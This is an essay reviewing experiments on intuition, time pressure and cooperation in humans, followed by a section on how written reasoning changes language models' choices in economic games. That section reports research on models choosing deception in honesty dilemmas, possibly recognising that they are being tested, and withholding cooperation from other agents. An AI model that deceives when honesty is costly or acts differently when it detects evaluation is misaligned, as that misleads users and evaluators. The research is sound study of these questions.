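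These results are almost the reverse of those from Zurich, where the faster half gave less when giving was unattractive and more when it was attractive. The difference is probably due to how well players understood the game. Krajbich and colleagues showed players what they would earn by giving everything or nothing, and left out the 29 people who failed a comprehension question. Recalde and colleagues used a payoff table that was harder to read and kept the people who misread it. A fast decision may mostly reflect a clear preference when people understand the game, but it may often be a guess when the game is confusing.

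But random guessing cannot fully explain the 2012 correlation. According to Krajbich and colleagues, people in that study gave slightly more than half of their money on average. Random guesses would have pulled the fast group's average down towards one half, yet that group gave more than the overall average. Confusion could explain the result only if confused people tended to give a lot, for instance because they thought giving everything would earn them the most.

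In *Cooperation in public good games. Calculated or confused?*, Goeschl and Lohse (2018) measured confusion by having people play with computers. The experimenters wrote the computers' contributions in advance on a covered poster in the room, and the computers received no payoff. A player who gave tokens to the pool therefore lost money and benefited nobody. Nearly half of the players gave something, although 92% understood that they were playing with a computer program.

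A deadline did not make these players give to computers more often. It should have if they were extending their cooperative habit to a program, as a defender of the social heuristics hypothesis could argue. The finding also suggests that haste did not confuse people, which agrees with the results of Isler, Maule and Starmer's timed questions. Haste did lead to more mistakes in the more complicated games of Recalde and colleagues.

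When the partners were human, a seven-second limit raised the share of players who gave nothing from 12% to 22%. Average contributions fell from 56% to 47%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.097). The fall was clearer among players who had not given to computers, whose contributions to other people were therefore more likely to be intended as cooperation. Goeschl and Lohse conclude that deliberation, not intuition, drives cooperation. But their estimate comes from only 220 people, and it is much further from zero than the average effect of time pressure across experiments. The share of players who gave exactly half doubled under the limit, from 11% to 22%. These players may have been confused, or they may have quickly applied a rule that an even split is fair.

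## Whether cooperative intuitions come from experience

The average effect of time pressure could be close to zero even if the social heuristics hypothesis is right about where intuitions come from, since a sample may include both people who have learned to cooperate and people who have learned to defect. The hypothesis needs evidence that experience changes how much people cooperate, and that it does so mainly by changing what they do without thinking. Researchers have found good evidence that experience affects cooperation, but much weaker evidence that it works through intuition.

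### Learning to cooperate in the laboratory

Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, tried to create cooperative and uncooperative habits in less than 20 minutes. They had 96 people play about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners. Two cooperators earned 4 units each per round and two defectors earned 1. In half the sessions, each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted eight rounds on average, and defecting on a cooperator earned 5. In the other sessions the chance was 1/8, so most games ended after one round, and defecting on a cooperator earned 6.

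Cooperation earns more than defection in the long games. If half of the partners play tit-for-tat and half always defect, a tit-for-tat player earns 19.5 units per game on average and a constant defector earns 10. In the short games, defecting on a cooperator gains 2 extra units immediately and risks less than half a unit of future earnings. People cooperated in 71% of decisions in the long games and 15% in the short ones. Peysakhovich and Rand gave the short-game players a larger starting balance, so the long-game players were not richer when the next part began.

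Everyone then played one-shot games with anonymous partners. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing.

| Decision | After short games | After long games |
|---|---|---|
| Share contributed to a public good | 26.2% | 39.5% |
| Share given in a dictator game | 9.5% | 22.7% |
| Share returned by the second player in a trust game | 22.1% | 33.7% |
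| Share offered in an ultimatum game | 35.0% | 38.3% |
| First players in a trust game who sent their money | 46.2% | 54.6% |

All of these differences are significant except the last. People who had played the long games also expected others to return more, but that can't explain what they gave in a dictator game, where the recipient does nothing. They might still have given more because they thought their recipients were nicer people who deserved it. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore ran an online version with 237 Americans whose recipients had not played the earlier games. Dictators gave 27.4% after a cooperative environment and 16.5% after an uncooperative one.

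The effect also carried over to punishment. In a second laboratory experiment, 122 people could spend up to 20 units to reduce the earnings of someone who had treated a third person selfishly. They spent about 9 units punishing the most selfish behaviour after the long games and 7 after the short ones. People who had played the long games also agreed more strongly that most people can be trusted.

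### Whether the carry-over works through intuition

To see whether the games had changed people's quick responses, Peysakhovich and Rand ended with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, two people's ages add up to 28 and one is 20 years older than the other. The younger is 4, but many people answer 8. The average share that people transferred over the five decisions depended on how they did:

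| Participants | After short games | After long games |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong answer (65 people) | 25% | 41% |
| No wrong answers (31 people) | 36% | 33% |

The environment changed the behaviour of the less reflective people but had little effect on the reflective ones. Punishment followed a similar pattern. This is the strongest evidence that experience works through intuition, but it doesn't support the rest of the hypothesis. If reflection makes people act in their own interest, the reflective participants should have given the least in both conditions. Instead they gave about a third, and after the short games they gave more than the others. Sending money in a trust game and making a decent ultimatum offer can be self-interested, but the other three decisions can't.

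The split also rests on 31 reflective people, and reflectiveness was not randomly assigned. They took the test after the games, and playing the games may affect the score. Isler and colleagues found in 2021 that people randomly assigned to a game about taking from a common pool then scored lower on the same kind of test than people assigned to a game about contributing to it. When half of them took the test again a year and a half later, the gap had disappeared.

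### How long a new habit lasts

Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018), in *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had 168 people play 25 rounds of long games and 25 rounds of short ones, in either order. Among those who switched from long to short games, cooperation fell from 48% to 40%, then declined further as they gradually learned to defect. Among those who switched from short to long games, it rose immediately from 18% to 55%. People who began with the short games started out about as cooperative as people who came to them from the long games, which suggests that everyday life had prepared them to cooperate much as the long games had.

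But the dictator gifts at the end did not depend on which games people had just finished. People gave 19.0 units out of 100 after the long games and 19.6 after the short ones. Everyone had played both sets, so their effects may have cancelled out, but a habit that 25 rounds can cancel is weak. Peysakhovich and Rand acknowledge that the effects of such games fade quickly in related experiments, and reply that daily life continually reinforces the habits people learn from it.

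If people are generous out of habit, anonymous experiments should weaken that habit. In *Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation*, McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) invited the same people to the laboratory twice to decide privately how much money to share with strangers and donate to charity. Nobody thanked them for giving or blamed them for keeping the money, and they gave less on the second visit. In *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?*, an essay about the study, McAuliffe leaves open whether the participants had formed a new habit or had thought the decision through. The social heuristics hypothesis allows both explanations, as does any theory in which people respond to what happened last time.

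Costa, Arantes and Keating (2022), in *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty*, tested a more specific prediction with 112 university students in Portugal who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They expected time pressure to increase cooperation early on, when players still relied on habits from outside the game, and to stop having an effect as players learned how others behaved. Cooperation fell over the rounds, and time pressure appeared to increase it in the first 50.

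### Experience with experiments

The claim that only newcomers cooperate intuitively goes back to the 2012 writing experiment. Rand and Kraft-Todd later reported that cooperation under time pressure fell steadily over two years on Mechanical Turk, as workers there grew used to such studies. The decline could have many causes, but it fits the idea that people bring a habit of cooperating into the laboratory and lose it there.

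Rand and Kraft-Todd tried to find out what experienced people lose. If they had learned a new habit of defecting, deciding in haste should have made them give less in the game where the experimenters multiplied contributions by six and giving everything paid best, but haste made no difference. Experienced people agreed slightly less strongly than inexperienced people that they trusted their first feelings about others (3.70 against 3.89 on a five-point scale). Rand and Kraft-Todd suggest that repeated experiments teach people to distrust their intuitions without changing the intuitions themselves.

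The evidence that time pressure makes inexperienced people more cooperative has not held up well. The 21-laboratory replication found no positive effect of time pressure among its 2,000 inexperienced students. Around 90% of the 3,653 participants in the 2021 experiments by Isler and colleagues also had no knowledge of public goods games, and time pressure did not make them more generous. Inexperienced participants may still differ from experienced ones, but inexperience alone does not produce the effect.

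### Trust and partners in daily life

A newcomer should cooperate intuitively only if the people around her usually cooperate. Rand and Kraft-Todd asked 963 Americans how much they could trust the people they dealt with every day. In the standard game, time pressure raised contributions, by 11.7 cents out of 40, only among newcomers with above-average trust.

That effect of 29 percentage points is several times the average in any of the meta-analyses, and it comes from only 34 people. The same regression implies that newcomers with a trust score of 2 out of 7 gave about 16 cents less when rushed, whereas the hypothesis predicts no change for them. Very few participants were that distrustful, so neither estimate is very reliable.

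People may also report high trust because they have just cooperated. Rand and Kraft-Todd argue that this would make trusting people look more generous at any speed, not only when rushed. A better answer is to change people's trust and see what happens. Montealegre and Jimenez-Leal (2019), in *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis*, had participants write about a time when trusting someone had turned out well or badly. In their laboratory study, 287 people in Colombia, most of them new to such research, then played a four-person public goods game. Their average contributions were:

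| | Time pressure | Time delay |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled trust turning out well | 67% | 69% |
| Recalled trust turning out badly | 59% | 60% |

Remembering good experiences raised contributions by 8 percentage points whether people hurried or waited, but the hypothesis predicts a larger rise under time pressure. A second study, online in the United Kingdom, encouraged people to decide intuitively or deliberately instead of timing them, and again trust did not increase intuitive cooperation.

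The Colombian result is limited because the writing task moved people's reported trust by less than one point on a ten-point scale, and only 26% of the rushed participants met the deadline. Writing one paragraph also can't replace years of dealing with reliable people. But trust did affect contributions, so the task was strong enough to change behaviour. Montealegre and Jimenez-Leal also asked participants how much they liked to follow their intuition, because they regard the Cognitive Reflection Test as a good measure of reflection but not of intuition. Trust did not have a larger effect on people who preferred intuition, contrary to what the reflection-test results in *Habits of Virtue* would suggest.

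### Comparisons across countries

Peysakhovich and Rand predict that people's one-shot generosity will vary between countries with how well institutions reward cooperation. They expect Americans to behave like people who have just played the long games, and people in countries with weak institutions to behave like those who have just played the short ones. Earlier cross-country studies link cooperation in such games to the rule of law. They also found that people in some countries with weaker institutions punish generous contributors, which Western students rarely do. *Habits of Virtue* found a little of this punishment after the short games, though the difference could be due to chance.

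In *Social setting, intuition, and experience in lab experiments*, Capraro and Cococcioni (2015) tested the role of experience directly in India. They reasoned that corruption and cronyism there would have taught people not to cooperate with strangers. They gave Indian workers on Mechanical Turk 20 cents each and doubled whatever a worker passed to a partner. The 449 people who understood the game gave 28% on average, compared with 52% in a similar game with Americans. The table shows how much they gave, with the figures for experienced people calculated from the published totals.

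| | Time pressure | Time delay |
|---|---|---|
| No experience of similar studies | 20% | 27% |
| Some experience | 30% | 29% |

Capraro and Cococcioni predicted that time pressure would not raise giving among people with uncooperative habits, and it did not raise giving among newcomers. Experienced people gave more than newcomers, but only when rushed. Researchers in the United States had reported the opposite, that experience lowers cooperation under time pressure. Capraro and Cococcioni suggest that Indian workers had learned from online experiments that cooperation benefits them there, and they count both of their results as support for the social heuristics hypothesis.

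The data don't establish that cooperative intuitions come from experience. The gap between experienced people and newcomers was about 8 points larger under time pressure than under delay, but with so few newcomers, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Experience was linked to giving only among people under time pressure who missed the deadline. Those who met it had the least time to think and showed no such difference, although only 14 of them were newcomers. Nor did anyone measure whether these workers had experienced cooperation in daily life or in earlier experiments.

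If national institutions shape students' first impulses, the effect of a deadline should also have differed between the countries in the 21-laboratory replication. No difference appeared, though individual laboratories' results were too noisy to rule out a small one.

Early generosity could also come from something other than habits learned from institutions. *Age-dependent changes in intuitive and deliberative cooperation* cites evidence that toddlers are spontaneously inclined towards fairness and cooperation, and that they prefer familiar people. This doesn't rule out learning, because toddlers have had time to learn from their families, but they are very unlikely to have learned from institutions such as the rule of law.

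### Contributing to a pool and taking from one

If people judge a new situation by its similarity to familiar ones, describing the same game differently could change their first impulse. Isler and colleagues tested this in 2021 by comparing their four-person contributing game with a taking version, in which the pool started with 40 tokens and each player could take up to 10. Leaving a token in the pool has the same effect as contributing one, so the payoffs are identical. Donating blood resembles the contributing version, while limiting fishing or the use of an effective antibiotic resembles the taking version.

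In the first experiment, with 2,056 people, some had to choose within 10 seconds and others had to wait 10 seconds before choosing. People cooperated more in the contributing version, but the time limits made no difference in either version. Because participants' answers suggested they had still deliberated under the deadline, Isler and colleagues shortened it to 5 seconds in a second experiment with 1,597 people.

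This time, rushed participants left or put an average of 6.20 tokens in the pool, compared with 6.50 for those who waited. The whole difference came from the taking version, where the average was about 5.8 tokens under time pressure and 6.4 after a delay. In the contributing version it was about 6.6 either way. The taking result fits the self-control account, since people who had to wait took less for themselves.

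This result only partly fits the view in *Rethinking spontaneous giving* that people's first impulse is selfish, because extreme haste should then have lowered contributions too.

In the contributing version, however, complete free-riding was less common under time pressure, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. Of the rushed people, 0.8% gave nothing, compared with 4.8% of those who waited. These percentages represent roughly 3 and 19 people, and Isler and colleagues had not planned the comparison. In the first experiment the difference was in the opposite direction, with 3.1% giving nothing under time pressure and 2.0% after a delay. Average contributions in the second experiment also stayed the same, so the delay must have made some other people more generous. Those who gave anything averaged about 6.9 tokens after waiting and 6.6 under time pressure.

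The evidence for a selfish impulse in the taking version is also modest. The difference between the two versions was barely significant (p = 0.046), and the time-limit effect was no longer significant when Isler and colleagues controlled separately for whether people knew what was best for themselves and whether they knew what was best for the group.

### Why strong reciprocity may explain more

The time limits changed cooperation by a few percentage points at most, and people who had to wait still contributed 67% of the tokens in one version and left 63% in the other. Isler and colleagues therefore looked for an explanation of why people still cooperated after deliberating. Strong reciprocity predicts that people will give more when they expect others to give more, even when they know that giving loses them money.

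To test this, they predicted each participant's contribution from what the participant would contribute at every possible group average and the participant's guess at the actual average. For example, someone who expects an average of 6, and would contribute 5 in that case, has a predicted contribution of 5. Researchers can compare this prediction with what the person actually contributed in the main game.

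On average, predicted contributions were 87% of actual ones in the contributing version and 91% in the taking version. The prediction was within one token of the actual choice for 57% of participants and off by six or more for only 6%. Predictions were about equally accurate for people who were rushed and people who waited. Fewer people matched their generosity to the group's in the taking version (52%) than in the contributing version (63%). Participants in that version also expected others to contribute less (5.05 tokens against 5.96) and considered complete free-riding less inappropriate. Strong reciprocity can therefore explain high cooperation in both versions and some of the difference between them.

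The social heuristics hypothesis explains less of this. If reflective people follow self-interest, people who understand the game, have played such games before or score well on the Cognitive Reflection Test should cooperate less. Isler and colleagues found that understanding, experience and test scores were each either linked to more cooperation or not clearly linked to it.

Their explanation leaves open where the preference comes from. People may match what they expect others to do because they value fairness, or because years of dealing with others have taught them a rule they still follow after reflecting. The same people made the choices and gave the answers used to predict them, so a wish to look consistent could have made the predictions more accurate. Still, the predictions show that most generosity in these games persists when people can reconsider, which Bear and Rand's baseline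 model doesn't allow.

Isler and colleagues point out that such generous participants are poor subjects for a test of intuitive cooperation. Those who waited gave 67%, so deciding quickly could raise giving by at most 33 percentage points. A test would be more likely to support the hypothesis if its participants were selfish when they deliberate but had long experience of cooperative partners.

### What the hypothesis rules out

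The theory that cooperative intuitions come from experience explains little if any result can be attributed to a suitable past experience. Researchers can infer cooperative habits when haste increases cooperation, and when it has no effect they can suggest that participants may have uncooperative habits or too much experience of experiments. They can also say that experience lowers intuitive cooperation in the United States and raises it in India, depending on what they assume people have learned. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, but researchers often chose them after seeing the data or without measuring the habits in question.

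Whatever people's habits are, the hypothesis does rule out deliberation increasing cooperation in a one-shot game among people who understand it, because reflection is supposed to reveal that defecting pays. The results of the taking version of the game appear to contradict this. People who waited took less, and the difference was about as large among those who understood the game (5.1 percentage points) as among those who didn't (5.9). Even if the habit in this case is selfish, because everyday life rewards people for helping themselves to what is available, people who waited should have been at least as selfish.

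That is one result of modest strength, and someone could accept it by dropping the assumption that reflective people are selfish. The remaining claim, that intuition favours whatever has usually been advantageous, would still be testable, but it would no longer predict the effect of deliberation. Cone and Rand consider the misapplication of everyday habits central to the hypothesis, but on this weaker version, giving to a stranger need not be a misapplication.

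A stronger test would manipulate both experience and time pressure in the same experiment. Researchers could randomly assign people to long or short repeated games, as Peysakhovich and Rand did, and then to either a delay or a time limit that nearly everyone can meet. If experience works through intuition, the earlier games should affect one-shot contributions much more under time pressure than after a delay. If contributions varied as much as in the Colombian study, about 1,400 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between these two effects. If the games affected people who waited just as much, as recalled trust did in Colombia, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

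Rand and Kraft-Todd propose another test of the hypothesis, based on a prediction that few other theories share. In the game where giving everything pays best, people who have learned to distrust others should give less when rushed than when they have time to think. Only 17% of the Americans in their study rated their trust below the middle of the scale, too few to test the prediction, so Rand and Kraft-Todd suggest running the test in countries where trust is low.

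## Language models that reason before choosing

A person given ten seconds to decide still does some thinking, and experimenters can't tell how much. They have more control over a language model, which can either answer at once or write out its reasoning first. Developers have trained some models, known as reasoning models, to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Several teams have compared models with and without reasoning in the games that psychologists use with people.

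### The first comparisons

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes most of its title from the 2012 paper on human cooperation. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally answers directly, play a four-player public goods game. Each player had 100 points to keep or contribute, and contributions were doubled, as in the human experiments.

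GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado then used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, and varied the number of steps. Most of the fall in cooperation came by five or six steps, and with 15 steps GPT-4o contributed in 33% of trials. In a separate test, showing the model its first answer and asking it to reflect and answer again lowered its cooperation by 58%.

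They also compared four pairs of models, again with 100 trials of each game:

| Model | Share given in a dictator game | Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in a public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
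| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version was less generous in every pair, but the size of the difference varied widely. Reasoning barely changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices in the two cooperation games. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated little even without reasoning, so not every language model's first response is generous. It gave away half its points in the dictator game, where a gift creates no extra value, but almost never gave in the prisoner's dilemma, where the gift doubled. This pattern would be strange if the model had a habit of cooperating.

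Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups made up only of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups made up only of o1 earned 740. These figures look like a group's total gain, out of a possible 4,000, over what it would have had if every member had kept everything. If so, they imply cooperation rates of about 98% and 19%, close to the rates Li and Shirado observed.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by keeping its points while they contributed, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. GPT-4o gradually contributed less and o1 somewhat more. In groups with two of each, cooperation ended below 50%.

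### A game with rewards and punishments

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied seven copies of the same model over 15 rounds of a game. In each round, each agent chose one of two groups, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and the members shared it equally. In one of the groups, members could then spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. An agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

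| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average payoff per round | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 43.5 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
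| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. But o3-mini, whose users can set how much it reasons, contributed more when set to reason more. If reasoning itself made models selfish, it should have contributed less.

Payoffs fell as contributions rose, probably because of punishment. Each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group, so the higher contributions alone should have raised the average payoff by about 2 tokens between low and high effort, but it fell by nearly 7. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, and o3-mini's ratio of punishments to rewards rose from 0.22 to 0.88. The trend is tentative because the high-effort figures come from a single run, as do those for o1-preview.

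DeepSeek-V3 contributed 72% of its tokens in this game, although it had rarely cooperated in Li and Shirado's one-shot games. Its cooperation here may have been strategic, since this game had repetition and sanctions. The free-riding of o1-mini may also have been partly a response to its partners, which were all copies of the same model. Once most copies contributed little, each had less to gain from contributing more.

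### What tests of later models found

These results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Tests published in 2026 cover more recent models, though not the newest, and find no general decline in cooperation among models that reason.

In the broadest study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the ten cooperation games, most of which lasted ten rounds, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Which company trained a model explained more of the variation than whether the model reasoned before choosing. These two rates are not quite comparable, because Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models.

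In three comparisons, models with and without reasoning faced the same kinds of opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of decisions without reasoning and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28.5% without and 26.5% with it. Given the published standard deviations, reasoning is unlikely to have reduced cooperation by more than about 5 percentage points in either model. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, cooperated in 36.6% of decisions, compared with 31.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not. Li and Shirado found the opposite for the same two models.

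The social heuristics hypothesis predicts little change in such repeated games, so the near-zero differences aren't evidence against it. The final round is more informative because the players knew it was the last and nobody could punish a defection afterward. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found a similar split in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 against two scripted partners. One partner was generous, always rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. The other cooperated just enough to keep its opponent cooperating, so that it could exploit that opponent. The three models cooperated in 91% of rounds with the generous partner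 and 18% with the exploitative one.

In the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, which suggests that the unconditional last-round defection in Affonso's experiment depended partly on the setting. GPT-5.2 cooperated while later rounds were at stake and defected when none remained, as a dual-process cooperator would after deliberating. Claude's last-round cooperation looks more like a preference that it keeps after deliberating.

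de Melo and colleagues also used a harmony game, in which cooperating earns each player the most whatever the other does. It serves the same purpose as Rand and Kraft-Todd's public goods game with contributions multiplied by six. Three older models without built-in reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time, sometimes explaining that they were matching a partner who had defected. The newer models always cooperated. Models that reason can therefore tell a dilemma from a game that only resembles one, and their defection elsewhere is not an indiscriminate dislike of giving.

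Other recent models show no cooperative first response for reasoning to override. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that six models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. But their prompts gave the models selfish goals, so even a direct answer could reflect the instruction. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought in the same four open models. The larger models cooperated when they answered directly, but the smallest, Llama-8B, almost always defected. Reasoning did not change all the models' behaviour in the same way.

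### Where reasoning helped

Reasoning can also lead a model to cooperate when there is a good argument for it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told models how similar their partner was to them, from 0 to 100%. If a more similar partner is more likely to make the same choice, similarity works like assortment in Bear and Rand's model, where cooperating is worthwhile when assortment exceeds c/b. With more reasoning effort, a Gemini model switched more sharply from defecting to cooperating as the stated similarity rose.

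Reasoning can raise or lower cooperation within one type of game. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. The prompt told the models to aim for long-term rewards. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined when the models were shown more past rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when shown the last two rounds and 21% when shown the last 80. Removing the written reasoning often made the decline smaller.

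But what the models wrote also mattered, as those that kept cooperating used more forward-looking language, while those that stopped wrote more about past behaviour and risk. Liu and colleagues therefore trained Mistral-7B, one of the models that stopped, on forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. When it could see 80 rounds, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across four games, three of which were not in the training material. This is good evidence that long-run planning can sustain cooperation. However, 98% of the reasoning texts selected for their style ended in a decision to cooperate, so the training may also have taught cooperation directly.

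Planning for the group can harm individual members. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a fishery and voted on laws that they wrote as computer programs. In the hardest version, the lake eventually supported a catch of only 28 fish per round, enough for four agents at 7 fish each but not for all five. With extended reasoning enabled, the share of runs that reached the end without anyone starving rose from 1 in 40 to 11 in 40.

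All 11 successes involved laws that removed members from the group. Reasoning made agents propose and approve such laws more often. When Rehm instead gave the group a starting reserve of 100 units, 11 of 40 runs again succeeded, and ten of those kept all five members. Extended reasoning also reduced overfishing. Whether the result counts as cooperative depends on whether it is judged by the group's survival or by its treatment of expelled members.

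Reasoning has its clearest positive effect on honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) presented models with dilemmas in which telling the truth meant losing something. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise. The researchers measured the model's preference either immediately after the question or after it had written 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning. Without reasoning, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning made honest answers more likely in several families of models, and longer reasoning generally made them more likely still. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with evidence that people become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

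They doubt that the models were persuaded by their own arguments. Another model, predicting the final choice from the reasoning alone, was right about 97% of the time when the choice was honest but only 53% when it was deceptive, hardly better than guessing. Rewording the question, sampling a new answer or adding noise to the model's internal activity also changed deceptive choices more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that writing any long passage moves the model among possible answers until it settles on a stable one, usually the honest one.

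If they are right, reasoning may have a similar effect in cooperation games. A model whose most stable answer is to defect could become less cooperative as it writes more, without having calculated that defection gives a higher payoff. Nobody has shown that this explains Li and Shirado's results, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a model's written reasoning as the cause of its choice.

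### What else changes besides reasoning

Most of the largest differences come from pairs of models trained separately. GPT-4o and o1 probably differ in their data, the feedback that shaped their answers and their safety training, as well as in whether they reason. Li and Shirado assume that models in the same family share foundations because their developers released them close together. Shared foundations would make the comparison fairer but would not hold the rest of the training constant.

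Comparing separately trained reasoning and chat models can be misleading about the effect of reasoning, as an example from outside cooperation shows. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) examined a social trait called warm restraint. The reasoning models sometimes scored much lower than the chat models in these comparisons. But when the researchers switched only reasoning on and off in 11 models, none scored significantly lower with reasoning and three scored significantly higher.

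Reasoning models also differ greatly from one another. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that required information held by the others. Sharing it took nothing from the sender, and the instructions told everyone to maximise the group's revenue. Among the reasoning models, groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as perfect players would have, groups of o3-mini 50%, and groups of the more capable o3 only 17%. When software made the requests automatically, so that low output meant agents weren't sending what others needed, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99% and o3 only 15%. Self-interest can't explain o3's result, because an agent gained nothing by withholding information.

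The wording of the prompt can also suggest a goal. Tewolde and colleagues explicitly asked for selfish play. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal but told agents that they were in a "public goods game", a term that appears mostly in discussions of free-riding. In Li and Shirado's chain-of-thought test, GPT-4o itself divided the decision into sub-problems. One five-step sequence ended with "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the game description had not told the model to put its own interest first. That step may be part of how reasoning lowers cooperation, or it may come from treating a social choice as a problem to solve.

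Their reflection test has a similar weakness. Asking the model to consider the outcomes and answer again draws its attention to points, and may also imply that its first answer was wrong. GPT-4o had almost always contributed, so any tendency to change its answer would lower cooperation. Researchers who told people to rely on emotion or reason had much the same problem.

Li and Shirado also stated in their prompt that future interaction between the players was uncertain. Their "single-shot" game was therefore not clearly one-shot in the sense that the social heuristics hypothesis requires. A reasoner who took the possibility of later rounds seriously might have had reason to cooperate.

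Another problem is that language models have almost certainly been trained on text about these games. Textbooks explain that a rational player defects in a prisoner's dilemma, and many articles describe the 2012 human experiments. A model that writes more has more chances to reproduce the standard analysis, so its defection may be a recalled answer to a familiar exercise. Li and Shirado hid the length of their repeated game partly because models might have been trained on the literature about it. Affonso labelled the options with random letters and varied their order, which removes words such as "cooperate" but keeps the familiar payoffs.

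Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Li and Shirado's instructions began by telling each model that it was taking part in a study. Human participants know this too, but developers train models to give answers that evaluators approve of. A model that reasons for longer has more chance to notice what an evaluator might be looking for. This could make it more generous if it takes the game as a test of character, or more likely to defect if it takes the game as a test of game theory.

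Running 100 trials with one model and one prompt measures precisely how that model responds to that wording, but it is not equivalent to testing 100 people. Even a tiny p-value does not show that the result would hold if the prompt were reworded.

### Designs that isolate reasoning

A better design keeps the same trained model and the same prompt and changes only the amount of reasoning. de Melo and colleagues, who acknowledge that their own comparison mixes reasoning with other changes between generations, recommend this with several levels of reasoning instead of two. The results that come closest for cooperation are:

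| Model and change | Game | Cooperation with less reasoning | Cooperation with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from a direct answer to 15 written steps | One public goods decision | 96% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking switched on | One public goods decision | 99% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking switched on | Mostly ten-round games | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking switched on | Mostly ten-round games | 28.5% | 26.5% |
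| o3-mini, from low to high effort | 15 rounds with sanctions | 46% of tokens | 63% of tokens |

Only the GPT-4o comparison shows a large fall in cooperation, and it is the only one in which the researchers also changed the prompt and the answer format. The other four comparisons use the model's own reasoning setting and show small falls or a rise. Only one of those four is a one-shot decision, the case that matters most to the hypothesis, so there is very little clean evidence on it.

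Turning off a model's thinking mode may not stop it from reasoning entirely. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3 models still reasoned in their ordinary answers when users turned thinking off. On one set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's answers with thinking off were about 40% as long as its answers with thinking on. Comparing the two modes may therefore mean comparing less reasoning with more, as in the human time-pressure experiments. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the model's preference between the options before it could write anything.

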